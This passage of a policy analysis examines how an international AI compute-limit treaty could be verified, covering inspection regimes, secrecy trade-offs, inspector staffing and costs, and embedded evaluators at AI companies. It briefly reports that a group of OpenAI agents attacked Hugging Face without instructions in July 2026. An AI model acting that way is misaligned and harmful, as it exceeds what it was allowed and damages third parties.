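Suppose *λ* = 10 percent, *k* = 1 and *S* = 5. Monitoring then has to detect at least 33 percent of efforts in each period if *G* is 30, and at least 78 percent if *G* is 50. Governments that expect advanced AI to bring a lasting advantage would put *G* very high and demand close monitoring.

The second requirement sets an upper limit on *τ*, because greater openness may improve the monitoring side's prospects in a conflict. If this limit is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, the two sides can't reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible if openness did no military harm.

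They test the argument on several historical cases. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of some war materials had become dangerously low, a shortage it could accept only as long as other countries didn't know about it. Limits on battleships needed no inspectors, since spies could easily see ships that large being built. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then concluded that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

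The conflict between proof and secrecy is worse when prohibited and permitted work share a building. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study limits on technology with both civilian and military uses. In Daley's summary, missiles in fixed silos are comparatively easy to recognize and observe from a distance, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A data center resembles both in some ways, because it is hard to hide but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence analysts.

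AI inspections also raise a danger that missile inspections did not. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while measuring a missile only gave an inspector information about it.

### Daley's reference case

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this argument to AI in his August 2026 article for the security site War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Larger runs would otherwise be illegal. Daley uses this reference case to find where verification would run into problems, and does not offer it as a finished plan.

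National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

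This agreement is meant to warn each government of the other's large runs, and AI development could continue under it. Daley acknowledges that a country would have little reason to join if it expected its lead to become permanent. Like the Uppsala proposal's visits after an anomaly, his managed access would miss an operator who could forge convincing records.

Daley's main technical requirement, which he calls filterability, is that evidence of compliance must be separable from all other information. The monitoring system and the rules around it must keep the two apart, and he doesn't consider a promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need sufficient. The inspected side must also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on.

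Baker and colleagues describe a method that would meet part of this requirement. The inspecting side would run secret tests on the operator's model inside a program that both sides had examined. The program could let the tests query the model without reading its weights, and return only a result such as "pass" or "fail", which carries at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion bits, so extracting the whole model this way would take about 15 million years at one test a minute. Letting the operator see the tests would reassure it more but could also help it cheat.

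Timing is much harder to hide. Daley warns that a series of results without details could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, power data and hiring news, and could keep them until better AI could extract more. In his own reference case, the declarations would also give a rival advance notice of large runs. No filter could remove this information, because the agreement is meant to provide it.

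Daley would test how much information a system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. He mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he thinks no one has yet shown that this can be done for a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

Even with good tests, a government would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley's example is the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Each inspection offered both evidence about a suspicious tremor and an opportunity for espionage. If seismographs had recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, for instance, seven inspections would have covered 10 percent of them and three about 4 percent. Scientists could have calculated those percentages, but not which one was enough. Daley regards both governments' numbers as political judgments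 about how much doubt they could accept.

He expects a similar dispute over AI and thinks it could escalate. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could make the dispute worse, because it would help monitors find both violations and secrets in the same data.

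The INF negotiations are evidence that governments can escape this cycle, since a narrower inspection satisfied both sides after a broader one had failed. But the INF negotiators had a sensor that could provide the evidence they needed without revealing the secret they wanted to protect, and AI negotiators don't yet have an equivalent that both sides trust.

### Resident inspectors and short-notice visitors

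Whether a resident inspector is more intrusive than one who visits for a day depends on what the host wants to protect.

| Information | Visitor at short notice | Resident inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Could copy them in one visit with access to the right machine | Needs the same access, but has more time to get around the rules or recruit an employee |
| Code | Can learn what the rules allow in a day | Can follow changes over months if allowed to read it; otherwise may pick up fragments from screens and conversations |
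| Customer data | Can see stored records if the rules allow | Can see the same records, and may also learn who the customers are |
| Rhythm of experiments | Sees little directly, but could reconstruct months of it from dated logs | Can notice busy periods, deliveries and staff working late, even without logs |
| Military use | May arrive before the host has hidden the signs | Gives the host time to prepare, but may notice closed areas and regular visits by officers |

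Access rules matter far more than length of stay for protecting model weights. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which an inspector could copy in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. In that time, a visitor with a storage device and a connection to the right server could do more damage than a resident inspector could in years outside the server rooms. The MIRI draft's ban on removing storage devices would help protect the weights but would do less for code, because an expert can remember a new training method after reading about it.

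Inspectors don't necessarily see more by visiting more often. Suppose they need to examine 300 chips a year. They could check all of them in one visit or 25 a month, and either way they would read 300 serial numbers and 300 logs. Monthly visits would give them more opportunities to look around and talk to staff. But if escorts took them straight to the selected racks, monthly visits might concern the operator less than one long visit with permission to search the whole site.

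Frequent visits can even protect some secrets, because they let the operator delete records sooner. If inspectors come once a year, the operator has to keep a year of logs to give them an unbroken history. With weekly visits, it might need to keep only a week's worth. If the logs included customers' messages, a spy who got into the archive would find a week of them instead of a year.

Short notice can make a visit more intrusive. Resident inspectors are predictable, so the host can arrange the building around them, but it can't easily hide patterns that become visible only over months. A company worried most about theft of its models might therefore accept resident inspectors who have no access to its computers, while a military that wants to hide when it is busy might prefer a few visits a year.

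### Who the inspectors work for

The host also has to consider who will receive an inspector's report. If rival states inspect each other, each government can rely on evidence from its own inspectors but has to expect the other side's inspectors to spy.

In principle, a neutral inspector could solve this problem. Coe and Vaynman describe a third party that receives full access and reveals only whether the state is complying. It could be an international agency like the IAEA or a body of approved experts. The "independent evaluators" in Miotti's draft might be such a body. The arrangement works only if both sides trust the inspectors. A government may suspect them of concealing its rival's violations, or fear that its rival has placed spies among them.

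That second fear has a historical basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM inspected Iraq's weapons programs. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. An agency with access to the world's leading AI models would be an even more attractive target, because a spy could steal something immediately useful. Keeping models and code out of inspectors' reach would protect against this better than relying on the inspectors' nationality.

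In the MIRI draft, unfiltered sharing with the United States and China appears to conflict with two other rules. After a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Under Article XIII, countries will not gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, but the sharing rule could be read to cover any copies the Technical Body has requested. Negotiators would have to decide which rule took priority before a company could know whether its models were protected from such access.

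An international agency that withheld details from its members could protect hosts better. The agency in the book version of MIRI's treaty would generally do this. But a government that received only a verdict would have to trust the agency's judgment, and Scher and colleagues expect neither the United States nor China to do so. As a compromise, the agency could give governments enough technical evidence to check the verdict, but no code, weights or customer data.

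Hosts could also have a say in who inspects them. The MIRI draft gives the inspected country the right to approve a challenge inspection team. This would let a host reject suspected spies, but also the experts most likely to find a violation. A list of inspectors that both sides approved in advance would reduce this risk, because the host wouldn't yet know which site they would visit.

An inspector's nationality can be a problem even when no secrets are at stake. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would follow the agreement without signing it. They note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. But Article IV of their agreement would require a representative of China to be on site to approve a larger training run, which Taiwan might find much harder to accept than a visit from an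 international agency.

### Military and intelligence data centers

Inspections are riskiest for armed forces and intelligence agencies, because a foreign inspector might learn which sites support military operations, where they are vulnerable and how quickly they could take on more work. The MIRI draft would allow lighter access at sensitive sites but would not exempt them. Harack and colleagues suggest studying containers, which would still need an inspection before armed forces moved them.

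The best argument for exempting military sites is that governments might otherwise reject the whole agreement. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors there might have gathered information that the United States could use to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman argue that complete transparency might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept, and that incomplete monitoring could still be enough. Similarly, an AI agreement that exempted military sites could still cover the large commercial data centers where companies train most of their leading models.

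Exemptions could also prevent dangerous misunderstandings. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. That office had also hidden the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. If that rule applied to military data centers, a government protecting an unrelated secret could look guilty.

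The case against exemptions is that the entire violation could take place in an exempt data center. Iran couldn't make a bomb at an explosives range without nuclear material, and the deal monitored the plants that could produce it. But a military data center with enough chips and electricity has almost everything it needs for a forbidden training run. With 10,000 H100s, it could reach the MIRI draft's limit in 28 hours. A government that wanted to cheat could move a company's researchers there and leave the company's own buildings open to inspectors. Even if this never happened, the rival government would have to plan for it and might start its own secret project.

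This objection is stronger than the comparison with Iran suggests, but it depends on how much computing is exempt. Governments could limit the total number of chips at all exempt sites so that a forbidden run would take at least a year. Inspectors could count the chips before delivery, so they would not have to enter the sites afterward. The limit would fail, however, if a government could add uncounted chips.

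If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as in the 28-hour example, about 3,200 of them would need a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A military could do a lot with that many chips, so an exemption might be practical under an agreement that restricted only very large runs. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same rule would allow only about 32 H100s in total. If armed forces wanted more, either they would have to accept monitoring by people or equipment, or the other side would have to accept that they could break the limit unnoticed.

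## How feasible the proposals are

Even if governments agreed on what inspectors may see, they would still have to hire and train them. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor the MIRI draft gives the number of resident inspectors needed, so the estimate below is a separate calculation, not taken from any proposal.

### Staffing the sites

Filling two posts at a site day and night would take 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 hours a year. If an inspector works 1,700 hours a year, one site would need about 10 inspectors and 100 sites about 1,030. If two rival states each insisted on filling two posts per site, they would need about 2,060 inspectors between them for 100 sites. If each site instead had two residents who worked only during the day, 100 sites would need 200, plus some cover for holidays.

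According to Shavit's paper, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that about 100 people at the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Filling two posts around the clock at 100 data centers would therefore take almost four times as many people as the IAEA had and ten times as many as the OPCW has. Having residents only during the day would take fewer people than the IAEA had, but about a third more than the roughly 150 residents the NRC had in late 2022.

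The figure of 1,030 may be too low. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at a single plant in Votkinsk, and at that rate 100 sites would need 3,000. The estimate also leaves out interpreters, analysts and the host's escorts.

Routine visits need far fewer people than resident inspectors do. The IAEA's inspectors spent about 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, or roughly 50 days each if their number had not changed since 2021. If a visit to a data center took as many working days as an average IAEA verification, monthly visits to 100 sites would require about 110 inspectors. If a trustworthy 90-day record made monthly visits sufficient, more than 900 fewer people would be needed in this example.

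The total depends heavily on how small a site the parties have to declare. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so at most 150 sites could have held 100,000 or more each. The table applies the same division to lower thresholds. The real numbers must be smaller, because many large sites are well above the threshold and some chips are in sites below it.

| Smallest site to declare, in H100-equivalents | Most sites possible | Two daytime residents per site | Two posts around the clock | Two posts for each of two states |
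|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 300 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 15,500 | 30,900 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 155,000 | 309,000 |

Even the middle row would require far more staff than any existing inspectorate has. Filling two permanent posts at each of the 1,360 large data centers that Synergy Research Group counted at the end of 2025 would take about 14,000 people. Fixed thresholds also require more staff over time. If the stock of chips tripled again in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the ceiling in the first row would rise from 150 sites to 450, and the round-the-clock staff from 1,550 to about 4,640.

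At the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the maximum number of sites would be over 900,000, which is why the draft would move small clusters into large buildings. Spreading all 15 million H100-equivalents evenly over 100 sites would put 150,000 in each, and each site would use about 195 megawatts at the power draw of actual H100s. A thousand inspectors could staff those sites, but somebody would first have to find or build the space, and the draft allows only 120 days for the move.

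### Recruiting inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the frontier may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The engineers would therefore earn about 4 to 38 times as much. These are one team's round numbers, and the engineers in question are among the best-paid people in the industry. Older inspectorates also recruit from fields where fewer private employers compete for the same people.

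The salaries would be affordable. At $130,000 each, 1,030 inspectors would cost about $134 million a year, close to Baker's figure of $150 million for the IAEA's whole verification budget in 2022. At $500,000 each, they would cost $515 million, the price of about 17,000 H100s. An agency tied to civil-service pay scales might have more trouble getting permission to pay such salaries than finding the money.

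A thousand inspectors wouldn't all need to be frontier AI engineers. Technicians can count chips, check seals and watch gates. But Article IV of the MIRI draft also requires that training code use only approved methods, and checking this takes someone an AI company would want to hire. If one inspector in ten earned $500,000 a year and the rest $130,000, salaries would total about $167 million a year.

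The treaty's terms would affect the pay gap. The MIRI draft would put many researchers at leading companies out of their current work, and some of them might apply to become inspectors. Under an agreement like Daley's, development would continue and the companies would keep competing to hire the same people.

Keeping inspectors is a separate problem. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. An agency with 1,030 inspectors and the same limit would have to replace about 147 a year, more than the number of people who now enforce the OPCW's convention. The NRC's seven-year limit applies to a single plant, so a resident inspector can move to another one. That rule would suit an AI agency better, because it reduces the risk of inspectors becoming too close to their hosts and lets the agency keep experienced staff.

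### Evaluators inside AI companies

The nearest thing to a resident inspector in AI today is an evaluator whom a company has invited in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier and proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods were producing AI that behaves as intended. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent.

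Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei also wrote of "permanent embedded evaluators" in his essay, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was put in charge of the work. Each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to access or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

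The two companies and their evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8 Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, much as a host country's escorts accompany treaty inspectors.

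On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

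Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews part of a risk report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. According to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, critics still see a conflict of interest like the one in private accounting, and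 some think only government regulation would solve it. OpenAI hadn't presented a plan of its own when that article appeared in mid-October.

Separate work by METR shows how much redaction can matter. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took about two and a half full-time people and some fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

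Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the study began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and is separate from it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how the October arrangement will work, though it shows what a company may want to redact.

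METR used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By November, Amodei wanted a law on embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for federal legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators' arrival but thinks the companies have not given them full employee-like access, mainly to protect intellectual property.

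### Why a treaty inspector's job is different

An evaluator depends on a company that wants the arrangement to succeed, or at least to look successful. The company chooses its evaluators, and under a voluntary scheme it can withdraw the invitation. A treaty inspector would work for a rival government or an international agency, and the host would be legally required to admit the inspection team even when it did not want the visit.

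Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in her own name, doubts that companies make claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A treaty inspector, by contrast, can ask much narrower questions with definite answers, such as whether a chip is in its place or whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but has to expect the host to falsify the evidence.

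Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. This is a good way for an evaluator to learn how a company works, but it is unlikely to reveal a secret project, since the people running it would say nothing. An evaluator with a desk at headquarters also can't count chips in a server hall elsewhere, and the company may rent those chips from another firm that hasn't invited any evaluators.

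Current limits on evaluators' access would also be a problem for inspections. METR can't see model architecture, partly because Anthropic worries about leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies. An inspector who reads the code of a training run, as the MIRI draft requires, can't avoid seeing the architecture. The neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose could keep it hidden during recomputation, but only with equipment that doesn't exist yet.

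Readers of a heavily redacted METR report can still decide to trust METR. But it is hard to imagine the Chinese government accepting an American nonprofit's assurance that an American company had obeyed a treaty if most of the evidence was redacted. The US government would be no easier to satisfy if the roles were reversed.

Negotiators could still borrow some of the rules. Separate teams would reduce leaks between inspected companies. A right to dispute redactions publicly would discourage a host from using managed access to hide a breach. The arrangements also give a few people practice working inside an AI company, though six evaluators would be too few to staff the two posts at even one data center around the clock.

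### The political position in late 2026

Amodei's third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be a challenge. He doesn't support a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China, whereas the MIRI draft would let China buy such chips for supervised use.

In September 2026, around a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced steps toward a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauds in his November essay. It also announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Miotti's draft treaty also includes a hotline, so one provision from the campaigners' texts now has a real counterpart. But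 a hotline carries only what each government chooses to report, and it doesn't give either side the right to enter the other's facilities.

Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in the limits that inspectors would enforce. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". At home, his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global AI governance. This suggests how the Chinese government could present an American request for inspections, though a newspaper's editorial line is weaker evidence than a government statement.

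An inspection agreement would therefore require both governments to change their positions considerably. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into some of its most valuable commercial buildings, and it would probably receive most of the visits. China would have to believe that the limits weren't a way to lock in an American lead. Routine inspections look unlikely in the near future. An exchange between technical experts on how inspections might work seems more realistic, since it could take place within the dialogue without committing either side to a limit.

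Positions can also change quickly. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. He changed his mind partly because of an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions. A worse incident might change governments' minds too, and they would then want inspections sooner than anyone could train inspectors or develop equipment.

### Preparing without a decision to slow down

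The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed ways to prepare before governments decide whether to slow AI down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes verification one of seven areas for action in 2026. It recommends speeding up the development of technology that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements. Diplomacy is a separate area, meant to keep international cooperation possible.

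They are concerned about AI that automates AI research. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing it down would outweigh the harms, so they look for measures that would be cheap or clearly useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The measures must also target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid penalizing the more cautious laboratories and countries.

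Verification research should be easily affordable, given how small the FlexHEG grants of 2024 were. Most of the equipment described in the studies of 2024 and 2025 needs years of development, so money spent only after governments reach an agreement would come too late for the agreement's first inspections.

The kind of slowdown that Fist and colleagues prefer would be difficult to inspect. Governments would set thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous, and companies that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. An inspector couldn't check this by counting chips or adding up FLOP, because the same chips could run both kinds of research. Someone would have to examine what the researchers and their AI systems were doing, which is closer to the job of METR's team or the MIRI draft's embedded auditors. A research program limited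 to verifying chip use would not solve this problem.

Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the US lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A bigger lead could give the United States more to offer, but by Daley's reasoning about lasting leads, it could also make the country less willing to sign.

Congress could help by creating records for inspectors to use, as Daley's plan would require. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that Fist and colleagues describe, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Inspectors could learn from these reports where to ask questions, but they would still need logs of chip use to check a limit on training.

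### What each proposal needs first

Every inspection needs the host's permission, so the ranking below lists political consent as a proposal's first need only if even a trial would require a bargain between governments. Proposals that first need trained people rank highest because a government could recruit and train them on its own within a year or two. Those that first need equipment come next because equipment takes longer and might not work. Those that first need political consent come last because funding can't guarantee it.

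| Rank | Proposal | Needs first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belfield's phased agency | Trained people | National institutes begin with tests and standards; remote monitoring comes in the fourth phase |
| 2 | Hardware checks in Baker (2023), Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart | Trained people | Inspectors can count chips and search rooms without new devices |
| 3 | Shavit's sampling | Working equipment | Chips must keep an honest log; the inspectorate can be fairly small |
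| 4 | Baker and colleagues' six layers | Working equipment | Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner than taps and sensors |
| 5 | Harack and colleagues' neutral data center | Working equipment | Both sides must trust the building and the devices that feed it |
| 6 | Daley's reference case | Political consent | Governments must agree how much doubt to accept; filters also need testing |
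| 7 | Andersson Sundén and colleagues' monitoring network | Political consent | States must create a new organization |
| 8 | AI Futures Project's Plan A | Political consent | The United States and China must make a deal and accept a shared power to halt chips |
| 9 | AI Frontiers' Whole-Lab Inspection | Political consent | Foreign inspectors could work beside employees in laboratories |
| 10 | Miotti's compute cap | Political consent | States accept a ban before they know who will inspect it |
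| 11 | Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft | Political consent | States accept a ban, move their chips and give two powers a say over larger training runs |

The last six proposals are ordered by a judgment of how much governments would have to give up, which is a poor guide to how fast a plan could start once they agreed. The MIRI draft comes last in the table, but it would send people to the major data centers on its first day and develop better equipment later. Shavit's scheme would have to wait for the right chips even after both governments signed. In a crisis, proposals near the bottom of the table might therefore be in use before some in the middle.

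The MIRI draft's quick start would need trained staff, which nobody has. A government could begin training staff at home by asking a willing company to let a team count its chips, check serial numbers and examine a sample for tampering. Timing this work would also provide measurements to replace two guesses behind the cost estimates: Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips a year for each inspector, and Baker's assumption that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day.
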